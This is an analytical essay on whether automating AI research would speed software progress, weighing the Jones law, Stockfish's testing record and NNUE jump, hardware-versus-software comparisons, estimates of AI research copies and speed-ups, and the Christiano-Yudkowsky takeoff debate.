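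The effect of a sudden increase in effort depends on both exponents, while steady progress depends only on their ratio, r. With an r of 0.825, a given growth rate of effort leads to the same long-run progress whether λ is 0.2 or 1. But if λ were 0.2, the hundredfold increase would speed progress up only 2.5-fold, and the return to 55% would take four and a half years. If λ were 1, it would speed progress up a hundredfold, and the return would take a year and a half. Data from a period in which effort and efficiency both grew exponentially can determine r but neither exponent on its own, so they cannot show what a sudden change in effort would do, even if effort was measured exactly.

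### Many small improvements

Growing effort can explain why a progress curve keeps the same slope for decades, but not why it has so few jumps. The Jones law treats progress as continuous, while developers improve real programs through separate changes, some of which could in principle be enormous.

Jones describes a version of the law that allows for this. In it, progress comes in steps that each raise efficiency by the same percentage, and the right-hand side of the law determines how often researchers complete a step. More effort makes the steps more frequent without changing their size.

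Imagine two chess engines that both improve at 55% a year on average. One gets about 25 improvements a year, each worth 2.2%, while the other gets one improvement every two years that triples its efficiency. If improvements arrive at random and independently, the actual number in a period will typically differ from the expected number, N, by about √N. For the first engine, which expects 25 improvements a year, the typical deviation is 5, or 20% of the total. For the second, which expects half an improvement a year, the typical deviation is larger than the average itself.

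Now let effort rise so that improvements come six times as often, leaving aside for the moment that they will get harder to find:

| | 25 small improvements a year | One large improvement every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Typical deviation from the average yearly gain, old effort | 20% | 141% |
| Typical deviation, six times as many improvements | 8% | 58% |
| Chance of a year with no improvement, old effort | practically zero | 61% |
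| Chance of such a year, six times as many improvements | practically zero | 5% |
| Size of one improvement, in time at the old trend | two weeks | two years |

The engine with many small improvements has a smooth progress curve before and after the change, but the curve is six times as steep afterwards. The other engine improves in large steps, even with perfectly steady research effort. More effort evens out its yearly totals, because good and bad luck cancel over more improvements, but each step still equals two years of progress at the old rate.

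A jump in effort therefore disrupts only one of the two sources of regularity. Where the slope was constant because effort grew at a constant rate, the curve bends sharply upwards after the jump and then gradually flattens. A curve that is the sum of many small steps still has no large ones. If Stockfish's improvements were worth 2.2% each, for example, about 90 of them would make up the 7.4-fold gain in the first year after the hundredfold rise in effort.

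Erdil and colleagues use the same idea in one of their statistical models, which treats progress as a random process whose speed depends on research effort. If the process runs six times as fast, average progress over a given period is six times as large, but ordinary random fluctuations grow only by the square root of six, about 2.4. Progress therefore becomes smoother relative to its trend.

That depends on the improvements being independent, and Erdil and colleagues also consider a model in which they are not. In that model, the same luck affects all the effort spent at a given moment, so extra effort magnifies good and bad periods equally and does not make the curve any smoother. This could plausibly happen with automated researchers. A thousand copies of one AI system might all overlook an idea for a year and then find it in the same week, which is less likely with a thousand people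 who have different training.

Improvements may also come in bursts. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models fields in which occasional radical innovations accompany continual refinement of the best existing method. The model produces long waits between some advances, clusters of others, and more variation in total progress than independent improvements would give. If the 25 small improvements in the example came in five bursts of five, the typical deviation in a year's progress would be 45% instead of 20%. With six times as many bursts, it would fall to 18%, so extra effort would still make yearly progress steadier, although progress would be more variable to begin with.

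Rare, very large improvements are a more serious problem. In simulations for *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), occasional random steps much larger than usual increased forecast errors over short periods but made little difference over long ones. This is reassuring for fields where large steps are only moderately large. But if the distribution of step sizes is extreme enough, one improvement can outweigh all the others combined, and adding more improvements does not average it out.

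Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues had to use a random process that allows sudden jumps to fit this improvement. When they left the jump out of the data, the fitted process was close to one with no large jumps, so years of small improvements had given almost no indication that a large one was possible. If a field gets one improvement of that size per decade, making its research six times as fast would bring one about every twenty months.

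## How fast research effort grew, and whether it set the pace

The Jones law can explain a steady software record only if research effort in the fields that produced it grew slowly and had some influence on their progress. Nobody recorded the hours worked across a whole field, so Erdil and colleagues estimated research effort by counting how many different people had published on each of four software subjects in OpenAlex, a public database of academic papers.

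### Counting authors

For each subject, they took from earlier studies how long software efficiency had needed to double, and divided the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of authors. Anyone who knows the first rate and the result can recover the second. For SAT solvers, efficiency doubled every two years, a continuous rate of 35% a year. The ratio is 4.17, so the number of authors grew by 35/4.17, or about 8% a year. The same calculation works for the other subjects:

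| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Growth of efficiency per year | Growth of authors per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 92% | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 76% | 46% |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 35% | 8% |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 11% | 7% |

(In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, "efficiency" here means needing fewer trials rather than less computation.)

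An error in the efficiency figures would not affect the last column, because the efficiency figure cancels out of the ratio. This matters for SAT, where the two-year doubling is a rough inference. Erdil and colleagues based it on Fichte and colleagues' finding that software had contributed at least as much as hardware, and on the assumption that hardware doubled every two years.

Solver research did grow slowly by this measure. The number of authors doubled every eight or nine years, only a little faster than research effort in the whole US economy, which grew by about 5% a year between 1948 and 2014. In computer vision, it doubled every 13 months. Premise 1 therefore fits solvers far better than machine learning. If these counts are roughly right, AI software's fast recent progress already reflects fast-growing effort, and automated researchers would have to make effort grow even faster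 to raise the long-run pace of progress.

Premise 1 also says that effort grew steadily, which these figures cannot confirm. They are averages based on the number of authors at the start and end of each period. A field that doubled its authors in one year and then had no growth for seven would have the same average as one that grew by 9% every year.

Measured growth also depends heavily on how the field is defined. Erdil and colleagues point out that for a chess engine, one could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. Narrow counts grow faster when a field is new, because they start from almost nothing. The computer vision count includes only papers that also concern deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), which few people in the field used in 2012. Many of the "new" authors must already have been working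 on computer vision with other methods, so 64% probably overstates how fast effort grew. The linear programming count is instead too broad, since it presumably includes many people who apply linear programming to practical problems and never try to improve a solver. It may also miss programmers of commercial solvers, who need not publish anything.

Even a complete and accurate list of authors would measure research effort poorly. An author may spend a week or a career on a subject. Across science, papers also have more authors than they used to, which raises the count even if nobody works harder. Counting people also leaves out the computers they use and the ideas they take from neighbouring fields. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who collected the US figures, also wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all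 contributed and they could not work out whose research to count. Solvers have the same problem on a smaller scale. A mixed integer solver spends much of its time solving linear programs, so it gets faster whenever somebody improves linear programming.

The four fields provide a crude test of premise 2. Ranking them by growth in author count gives the same order as ranking them by growth in efficiency, as expected if effort sets the pace. But the two rankings would match by chance 1 time in 24, and fast progress also attracts researchers, which would produce the same order. The two solver fields, SAT and linear programming, also fit poorly. Their author counts grew at nearly the same rate, yet efficiency grew three times as fast for SAT.

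### What steady growth hides

A closer look at a single field can't show how much research effort mattered if both effort and efficiency grew exponentially. Suppose the SAT figures are exactly right and both growth rates were constant. The Jones law then fits perfectly with an effort exponent λ of 1 and a difficulty exponent β of 0.24, but it fits just as well with a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.12, or with both at zero. If both are zero, SAT solvers improved at 35% a year regardless of how many people worked on them, and even a hundredfold increase in researchers would not change that rate.

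Statisticians call this an identification problem. Even r, the ratio of the exponents, depends on assuming that effort has some influence, because dividing one growth rate by another gives a number whether or not the two quantities are related.

Real data are never perfectly exponential, and irregularities, such as efficiency slowing a few years after effort does, help to estimate λ and β separately. How much they help depends on the correlation ρ between the logarithms of effort and efficiency. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the useful number of observations is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ². In the US data from 1948 to 2014, the correlation is 0.974. Since 1 − 0.974² is about 0.05, the 67 yearly observations count as roughly three, and the law has three unknown constants even before allowing for noise.

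Erdil and colleagues fitted the law anyway. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. When they repeated the fit on 100 redrawn versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that adding researchers slowed progress. In a formal test, they could not reject the hypothesis that research effort had no influence on US productivity (p = 0.13). They conclude that anyone who believes a growing number of researchers drove US productivity must have other reasons to believe it.

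A test with about three useful observations would often miss a strong effect, so this result is not evidence that effort has no influence. It does mean that the best-known estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, including those for computer chips, rest on an assumption about λ, which Bloom and his co-authors set to 1. Erdil and colleagues accept that r is reasonably well determined if λ is clearly above zero, and say that their criticism also applies to the other fields in the same study.

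Researchers who study manufacturing costs have faced the same difficulty. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed in 1936 that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how many units are made. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the two in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using records of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did almost as well because production had grown roughly exponentially.

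If total production of some device doubles every five years and each doubling cuts its cost by 20%, the cost falls by 4.4% a year. A Moore's law with that rate would fit the price history equally well. The two laws give different predictions only if production starts to grow at a different rate. If it doubled every two and a half years, the cost would fall by 8.5% a year under Wright's law but still by 4.4% under Moore's law. How automated researchers would affect software progress is the same kind of question, and data from decades of steady growth cannot answer it.

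### The Stockfish test

Stockfish is more informative because its testing effort rose and fell, and its efficiency did not simply rise and fall with it. Its developers test almost every proposed change on Fishtest, a web application that Gary Linscott set up in early 2013. Fishtest uses volunteers' computers to play the changed engine against the unchanged one, and the developers keep the change if the results are good enough. This process also produces a public daily record of how many tests the project completed.

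Erdil and colleagues combined that record with 255 measurements of the engine's strength, converting Elo gains into efficiency as described earlier. To allow for luck, they used a random version of the Jones law that permits sudden jumps. In this version, progress varies more around its average when effort rises or improvements become easier to find. The exponents that made the actual record most probable were a λ of 0.392 and a β of 0.476.

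The important comparison is with a version in which λ is zero, so that progress does not depend on the number of tests. If that version were true, there would be about a 0.4% chance of data favouring the version with effort this strongly (p = 0.004). In a stricter check, Erdil and colleagues fitted both versions to the first 80% of the data and compared their forecasts of the remaining 20%. The version with effort made the later data about 16 times as probable (a difference of 2.79 nats, a logarithmic unit). That is an advantage of 5 or 6% for each of the roughly 50 measurements. Erdil and colleagues call the advantage slight, and write that a different model or additional controls could plausibly overturn the result.

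Simple growth rates can also be misleading. Dividing the growth of Stockfish's efficiency by the growth of its tests gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value, because Stockfish was not in settled growth. Nobody knows whether growth was settled in the fields that have only author counts.

The measure of efficiency is also doubtful, because it relies on matches between versions of Stockfish, which exaggerate gains in strength. In the LessWrong post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) reports that Stockfish 13 is 631 Elo stronger than Stockfish 3 in the project's own tests but only 379 stronger on a rating list that includes many engines. When he measured efficiency directly, by giving the old version more time until it matched the new one, the old version needed about 32 times as much computation. Erdil and colleagues' conversion would turn 631 Elo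 into an 82-fold gain. If the exaggeration is uniform, it makes efficiency seem to grow about a quarter too fast but leaves the estimate of λ unchanged.

Cause and effect are harder to sort out, because the number of tests may follow progress as well as drive it. Volunteers may lend more computers, and programmers may propose more changes, when the engine is improving quickly or someone has just found a promising line of work. Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, something that changes the amount of effort for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is. For instance, if a university had lent Fishtest its idle computers every summer, researchers could check whether Stockfish improved faster every autumn. Erdil and colleagues looked for a good instrument but did not find one.

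At least one piece of evidence suggests that effort follows progress. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the numbers of code changes and ideas in the Stockfish project increased significantly after the engine adopted a neural network in 2020. If the network also made further gains easier to find, the regression would attribute some of the network's effect to the extra tests. But if developers ran more tests whenever progress was slow, the regression would understate the effect of tests.

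The result is also based on the number of tests, not the number of people. Hair's blog post *Stockfish Progression* put Fishtest's total at over 15,000 tests and 600 years of processor time, or about two weeks on one processor per test. By June 2018, the project had 162 developers and 1,130 testers, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Each test requires an idea from a developer and computing time from volunteers, so the daily number of tests depends on both. Twice as many developers sharing the same computers would have had more ideas to choose from but might not have completed more tests. The λ of 0.392 is therefore an estimate of what happens when ideas and computing grow together, and it does not show what extra ideas alone would do.

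### When Fishtest opened

The opening of Fishtest in 2013 is the closest thing to an experiment in the record, because it gave an existing engine much more testing in a short time. The regression relies on Fishtest's own data, so it starts too late to capture the change. But the computer chess enthusiast Adam Hair, in *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, measured the engine's strength before and after Fishtest opened. He took roughly one version a month from late 2012 onwards, ran them all on the same type of processor, and had each version play 100 games against every other. Each rating has a statistical error of about 6 to 8 Elo.

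Before Fishtest, Stockfish was going nowhere. The version of February 2013 had the same rating as the official release of the previous September, and the versions of December and January were weaker than that release. Progress then took off:

| February to February | Gain in Elo | Gain in efficiency (same conversion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 216 | 4.5-fold |
| 2014–2015 | 84 | 1.8-fold |
| 2015–2016 | 80 | 1.7-fold |
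| 2016–2017 | 90 | 1.9-fold |

A sudden rise in effort should produce roughly this pattern, a burst of progress followed by a slower pace as the easier improvements run out. It is the most vivid evidence for premise 2 in the record of chess engines. On its face, it is also more persuasive than the regression, because Stockfish had been stagnating before the change, so the timing did not depend on a run of good results.

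However, besides increasing the amount of testing, Fishtest opened the project to anyone with an idea and made it routine to accept a change only on statistical evidence. Hair writes that building a strong engine had turned from a mixture of art and computer science into an engineering process. Better judgement about which changes to keep would have sped up progress even with the same number of tests. Linscott's forum thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* mentions "up to six computers" in the early days. The engine gained only about 12 Elo in the first two months, then 42 in the third. A record of how many computers had joined by then would help to separate the effect of more testing from that of the other changes, but Hair's ratings do not include one.

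Stockfish was also catching up with stronger rivals. Rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, a table of the best engine in each year, has Houdini and Komodo in first place from 2011 to 2015, and Stockfish not until 2016. Rediscovering or borrowing techniques that the leading engines already use is easier for a trailing engine's developers than finding new ones. In 2013, when Stockfish was improving fastest, the best engine was just 7 Elo stronger than the best engine of 2012.

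Over longer periods, progress at the frontier did not speed up after Fishtest, a large open project with hundreds of volunteers, began. On that list, the best available engine gained 40 Elo a year both from 2006 to 2012 and from 2012 to 2019. A defender of premise 2 could reply that the other teams' effort may have been growing all along, and that without Fishtest the pace would have dropped as improvements got harder to find. Both are possible. Commercial teams did not publish how much testing they did, so the total effort behind the best engines is unknown.

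### The neural network of 2020

The Stockfish project announced that its developers merged NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network", into the engine on 6 August 2020. Until then, Stockfish had scored positions with rules that programmers wrote and tuned by hand. The network learns to score positions from examples and is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. After each move, it recomputes only the part of its calculation that the move affects, so the engine can still search very deeply.

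Estimates of the jump vary between rating lists. In the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, is rated 168 Elo above Stockfish 11 in fast games and 105 and 90 Elo above it in two slower kinds of game. At the pace of the two preceding years, these gains would have taken between two and four and a half years. They include eight months of ordinary improvements, so the network's own contribution was somewhat smaller. In *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* (2021), Ed Schröder, who programmed the older engine Rebel, compared three other lists and found gains of 43, 95 and 116 Elo. He thought the lists differed partly because they calculate ratings from game results in different ways. On the list with the smallest gain, the best engine's progress in 2020 looks typical.

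A burst of testing cannot explain the jump. At 55% a year, the engine would normally gain less than 5% in a month. If it instead gained about 100 Elo, which is one doubling of efficiency, within a month, progress would have to run about 15 times as fast as usual. With a λ of 0.392, that would require a thousandfold increase in the number of tests, but testing grew no more than tenfold over the whole decade.

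Fishtest did not measure the work that went into NNUE. Japanese programmers designed it for engines that play shogi, a relative of chess, and a shogi programmer adapted it for Stockfish. This kind of spillover makes it hard to choose a measure of effort. Counting all work on game-playing programs would include the shogi research and make the jump easier to explain, whereas counting only Stockfish's tests would leave it to be explained by luck, which is effectively the role of the random steps in the model.

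The network also made training part of the research effort. When Stockfish 14 was released in 2021, the Stockfish project described a new program that trains a high-quality network on graphics processors within a couple of hours. The number of tests per day does not include the computation used for training, so since 2020 it has been a less complete measure of the effort put into the engine.

NNUE limits how broadly premise 2 applies. More tests probably help developers find and confirm ordinary improvements faster, but the largest single step in Stockfish's history came from outside its testing system. One example cannot show whether more effort brings such steps sooner. Stockfish's rating also has not risen faster since then, despite the extra activity. In the slower of the two most common kinds of test game, it gained 48 Elo a year between early 2018 and early 2020, and 26 a year between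 September 2020 and January 2026, on the Computer Chess Index. Strong engines draw most games against each other, which compresses the ratings at the top, so these figures are only weak evidence of a real slowdown, and they provide no evidence of a lasting speed-up.

### Did better hardware drive the record?

Hanson attributes the record mainly to faster computers, which let programmers find and use better algorithms, and thinks the number of programmers mattered much less. Part of that idea is easy to test. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano divided the progress of chess engines into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He wanted to know how much a massive investment in software research would achieve. The third kind of gain is misleading for that purpose because it would not have occurred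 without the hardware.

He proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one, and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran them convincingly. In one match, the old engine runs on a computer of its own time, and the tester measures how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. In the other, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester measures how much computation the old engine needs to keep up. If the new engine has a 100-fold advantage in the first match and a 10,000-fold advantage in the second, much of its superiority comes from making good use of large computers. If the two numbers are equal, adaptation to larger computers played no part.

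A comparison of Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13 by hippke found that the software improved about 32-fold over eight years, while a good home processor became about eight times faster. He also ran the test in reverse, slowing the new version until it matched the old one, and got a factor of about 27, though from only ten games. The similar results suggest that little of this progress was adaptation to faster hardware. But he ran the first comparison only in very fast games, so the two tests may not have differed enough in computing power to reveal any adaptation.

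To cover a longer span, he used Rebel 6, an engine from the mid-1990s. On a fast modern server, Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. From this he calculated that about 200 times the original computing power had made Rebel 274 Elo stronger, and that better software accounted for the other 941 points of the gap. In a separate comparison, Rebel needed about 800 times as much computation as Stockfish to play equally well.

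Measured in Elo, hardware accounts for as much as half of the gain over eight years but only 23% over 25 years. hippke explains that each doubling of computing power adds fewer points than the last, so hardware's share shrinks over longer periods. The split is more stable when counted in doublings. Software contributed five doublings and hardware three over the shorter period, while software contributed between nine and ten and hardware seven or eight over the longer one. This is roughly the near-equality that prompted Hanson's question.

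The 800-fold figure comes from games in which Rebel had modern amounts of computation, so it includes any adaptation. Tests with Stockfish 8 suggest only about a 50-fold reduction in the computation needed to play at the level of the 1995 world computer chess champion. Adaptation could explain some of the difference, but so could the four years of further work that went into Stockfish 13. The old engines also differed, so comparing the two figures is not the experiment that Christiano asked for.

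Several commenters on Christiano's question thought it left out the most important way hardware helps. One argued that the strongest engines owe their strength to neural networks that nobody could have trained on the computers of twenty years ago, and that the main ideas behind them are old. Christiano had foreseen part of this. He wanted to exclude knowledge that engines had gained from large computations, and would have preferred a version of Stockfish from before it adopted the NNUE neural network. Stockfish 13 includes that network, so some of the progress attributed to software in hippke's figures came from faster machines during development. Memory seems to matter less. One commenter expected modern engines to depend heavily on large memories, but hippke reports that changing the size of Stockfish's main memory table changes its rating by only a few Elo.

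Hanson's main claim is about how programmers find improvements, whereas these matches test how well the finished engines run. The Stockfish regression is more relevant to his claim and gives it some support. It measures effort by the number of test runs, which require computers. An eightfold gain in processor speed over eight years is about 26% a year, while the number of tests grew by 23% a year. If the volunteers replaced their computers as often as other people do, and an average test kept requiring the same amount of computation, better hardware could account for all the growth in testing without any additional volunteers.

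Premise 2 survives this if research effort includes test runs, as it does in this argument. On that definition, both the regression and the burst of 2013 support the claim that more effort brings faster progress, and together they make the Stockfish evidence moderately good. But Hanson and a believer in "faster engineers" can both accept that evidence, because the number of ideas and the computing power to test them rose together. We don't know what would have happened with many more developers and no more tests, which is roughly the situation automated researchers would face with a fixed stock of computers.

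## How automated researchers would change research effort

Human research workforces grow slowly, partly because raising and educating a researcher takes more than twenty years. The number of authors publishing on SAT solvers, for example, doubled every eight or nine years. An AI system takes months to train, but copying it takes minutes, and a company can run as many copies as its computers allow. Premise 3 depends largely on this difference.

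AI labour would also differ from human labour in speed, quality and cost. AI companies can make a copy of an AI system think faster by giving it more chips, but they can't hire people who think ten times as fast as their colleagues. The best human researchers are scarce, but a company can copy its best AI system without any loss of quality. Companies pay for each copy's computing time instead of a salary, so AI labour gets cheaper whenever hardware or software improves. Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. If that continued for five years and a company used the whole gain to run more copies, it could run about a thousand times as many on the same computers. Over the same period, a human workforce that doubles every eight years would grow by just over half.

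### Counting the copies

Training an AI system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training a system has enough computers to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate that a company with a leading system of early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while producing a token takes about two. Let P be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, T the length of training in seconds, and v the number of tokens each copy produces per second. Then

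operations per second available = 6PD/T

operations per second for one copy = 2Pv

number of copies = 3D/(vT)

The chips that train a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could then run about 400,000 copies of it at once, each producing 13 tokens (about ten words) a second. The model's size doesn't affect this estimate, because the computation needed to train the model and to run it both grow in proportion to its size. The estimate assumes that the chips are as efficient at running the model as at training it.

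The number of copies rises as training gets bigger. If developers use 100 times as much computation and split the increase evenly between more parameters and more text, D grows tenfold. With the same training time, they could run four million copies. Eth and Davidson expect "many millions" within a few years, assuming companies use efficiency gains to run more copies rather than faster ones. They think perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some kind of AI software research, most of them not on the leading systems.

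The weakest step in the argument is from the number of copies to the number of researchers they equal. The first AI systems that can do all of the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge. If the ratio were 3,000 to 1, the copies would do the work of about 3,300 experts. They would take five years to match over three million experts if efficiency doubled every six months, or ten months if it doubled every month. So full automation could begin with an AI workforce no larger than the human one, even if it later became enormous.

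### Why speed is worth more than numbers

Researchers tend to repeat more of one another's work as their number grows, which is one reason λ is usually below 1. If a field has 100 equally promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random, ten researchers will try between nine and ten different ideas on average, a hundred will try 63, and a thousand will try nearly all of them, with about ten people on each. One reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 blog post by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, worried that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Assigning the ideas centrally would prevent this, and AI systems may be better than people at sharing what they know. But someone still has to combine the results and decide what to try next, which gets harder as the number of groups grows.

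A faster researcher doesn't have these problems and, as Yudkowsky pointed out, can also get through a chain of dependent discoveries sooner.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to the square root of research labour when experiment compute is fixed. They treat research labour as proportional to thinking speed and to the number of copies raised to the power 0.6, which allows for duplicated work. In the Jones law, λ is therefore 0.5 if effort rises through faster thinking and 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6) if it rises through more copies.

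Their example is a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The extra copies multiply the pace of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the extra speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they make progress 15 times as fast. On the same assumptions, other ways of dividing up the 900-fold increase in labour give very different results:

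| Increase in copies | Increase in speed | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 900-fold | none | 8 times |
| 30-fold | 30-fold | 15 times |
| none | 900-fold | 30 times |

With the λ of 0.392 from the Stockfish record, a 900-fold increase in effort would give a factor of 14. The agreement is partly luck, because Stockfish's developers gained computing power along with ideas.

The result depends heavily on the square root, which is an exponent of 0.5 on labour. With an exponent of 0.3, the same company would make progress only 5 times as fast, and with 0.7, 45 times as fast. Nobody has measured this exponent for AI research.

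### Estimates of the initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden therefore compare several methods. They ask how much faster software would progress than it did in 2020–2024, just after a company makes the 30-by-30 replacement and before any further improvement in the AI systems:

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five researchers' overall guesses | 10 |
| The same researchers' guesses for each source of gain, combined | 28 |
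| Interviews about working with a tenth of the computing power | 21 |
| Analysis of particular gains, if AI matches top programmers | 5 |
| The same analysis, if AI matches the best researchers | 417 |
| The formula above | 15 |

The five researchers' figures for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden doubled the mean because they attribute half of recent progress to software. In the interviews, researchers thought they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, which suggests that a shortage of computing power would hold back a much larger workforce less than one might expect. The interviews and the analysis of particular gains come from the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast.

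The gap between the figures of 5 and 417 shows how much depends on quality. Most of that gap comes from what AI researchers call research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Davidson and Houlden think their AI systems would probably be closer to the top programmers than to the best researchers.

They settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, giving a 25% chance each to 2–4, 4–8, 8–16 and 16–32. Nearly all of their methods gave more than 8, but they chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by then. Eth and Davidson give a lower ballpark figure of three to six times, suggesting that software efficiency might double every month or two instead of every six months.

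A wide range is appropriate because almost all of the evidence is opinion. Five people answered the survey, and none has worked in a laboratory with 900 times the labour. The methods also share assumptions, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be. The range applies to a company that already has the 30-by-30 workforce, but the first fully automated laboratory might have much less labour.

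### Slow corporations

Most people find it hard to imagine what 200,000 very fast researchers would achieve. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest imagining the opposite change, in which a company has far fewer and slower researchers than today. They describe three companies with the same total computation, equal to ten million of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a year:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
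|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median of a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | All at the level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp represents the same company after automation. AutomatedCorp's "50 years" represent one calendar year in which AI systems think 50 times as fast as people, including a factor of three because they work around the clock.

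Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He argues that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also speed up progress at least tenfold, because the change in researchers' speed is similar and the change in their number is even larger. His best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp would hardly be faster has to explain why extra labour would stop helping at the level of today's workforce.

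Davidson and Houlden's exponents give nearly the same answers. Leaving quality aside, NormalCorp would be 11 times as fast as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp 23 times as fast as NormalCorp. But the agreement doesn't confirm the argument, because a formula with constant exponents assumes the symmetry that the thought experiment is supposed to establish.

The symmetry breaks if every research step at NormalCorp consists of equal amounts of thinking and waiting for an experiment, and the two cannot overlap. If thinking takes 50 times as long, the step takes about 25 times as long. If thinking takes a fiftieth of the time, the step still takes just over half as long, so progress doesn't quite double. Someone who believed this could consistently expect SlowCorp to do very badly and AutomatedCorp to be unimpressive.

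Greenblatt and Lifland consider a similar objection, that companies may already have the right balance of labour and computing power, just as a wheat farm with the right amount of water loses more from a drought than it gains from extra water. They reply that the computing power available to AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years, so research can't depend on keeping its ratio to labour within one narrow range. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people. A laboratory like NormalCorp would seem as astonishing to these aliens as the automated company seems to people, and the aliens would have the same reasons to suspect that faster researchers wouldn't help.

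Commenters on the post gave two good answers to the point about computation. One was that progress may depend on the number of experiments close to the scale of the largest systems, and this number did not grow ten-million-fold. The other was that AI research adapted to the extra computation over many years. A company suddenly left with 625,000 chips per researcher would struggle, but one that had always worked that way would have automated far more of its testing and would be much less slow. AutomatedCorp should be compared with the company that had time to adapt, because AI systems that think 50 times as fast could reorganise their work quickly. How slow that company would be is unknown.

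The thought experiment therefore makes a very small speed-up hard to defend without a specific bottleneck, such as waiting for experiments. It is less useful for estimating the size of the speed-up, because the tenfold and twentyfold figures are no more reliable than the initial guess about SlowCorp.

### Automating part of the work

AI systems will probably do some research tasks long before they can do all of them. Imagine a project that takes a team 100 days. AI systems do part of the work 30 times as fast, and people do the rest at their usual speed, one task after another. The last column again assumes that the pace of software progress rises with the square root of the speed of labour:

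| Share of the work AI does | Days per project | Speed of research labour | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 90 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 52 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 13 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 3.3 | 30 | 5.5 |

If a project takes people 100 days, automating the first half of the work saves 48 days but doesn't quite double the speed of labour, while automating the last tenth saves fewer than ten days and nearly quadruples it. While people still do a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast AI systems could not make labour more than ten times as fast, because the human part would still take ten days. Extra copies would mostly be idle during that time. Until automation is nearly complete, counting potential copies therefore overstates the available research effort.

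These figures assume that people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining ones, as Eth and Davidson expect. The remaining tasks may be avoidable, in which case the gains would come earlier than in the table. For example, if AI systems were poor at choosing experiments, a laboratory could let them run more experiments and rely less on good choices. The gains would come later if people had to spend a lot of time checking the AI systems' work.

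### Mediocre research before excellent research

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a general reason to expect this intermediate stage. A slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. AI systems capable of mediocre research should therefore appear before systems capable of excellent research. By the time the excellent systems arrived, AI would already have sped up research and used up some of the easy improvements.

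*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar path. Early programming assistants speed up AI research a little, later systems speed it up more, and systems close to human level eventually do most of the work. The alternative is that a single insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, with no useful systems in between.

Yudkowsky thinks the intermediate stage may not matter much. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the two disagree mainly about Christiano's further claim that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky accepts that some worse version will always come first, but denies that 95% of the technology gives even 10% of the effect. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's impact. His other example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. It added only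 a little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in Go performance.

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI developers try to make useful systems at every stage. Yudkowsky replies that the example still shows that a small change in design can produce much broader abilities, whatever evolution selected for.

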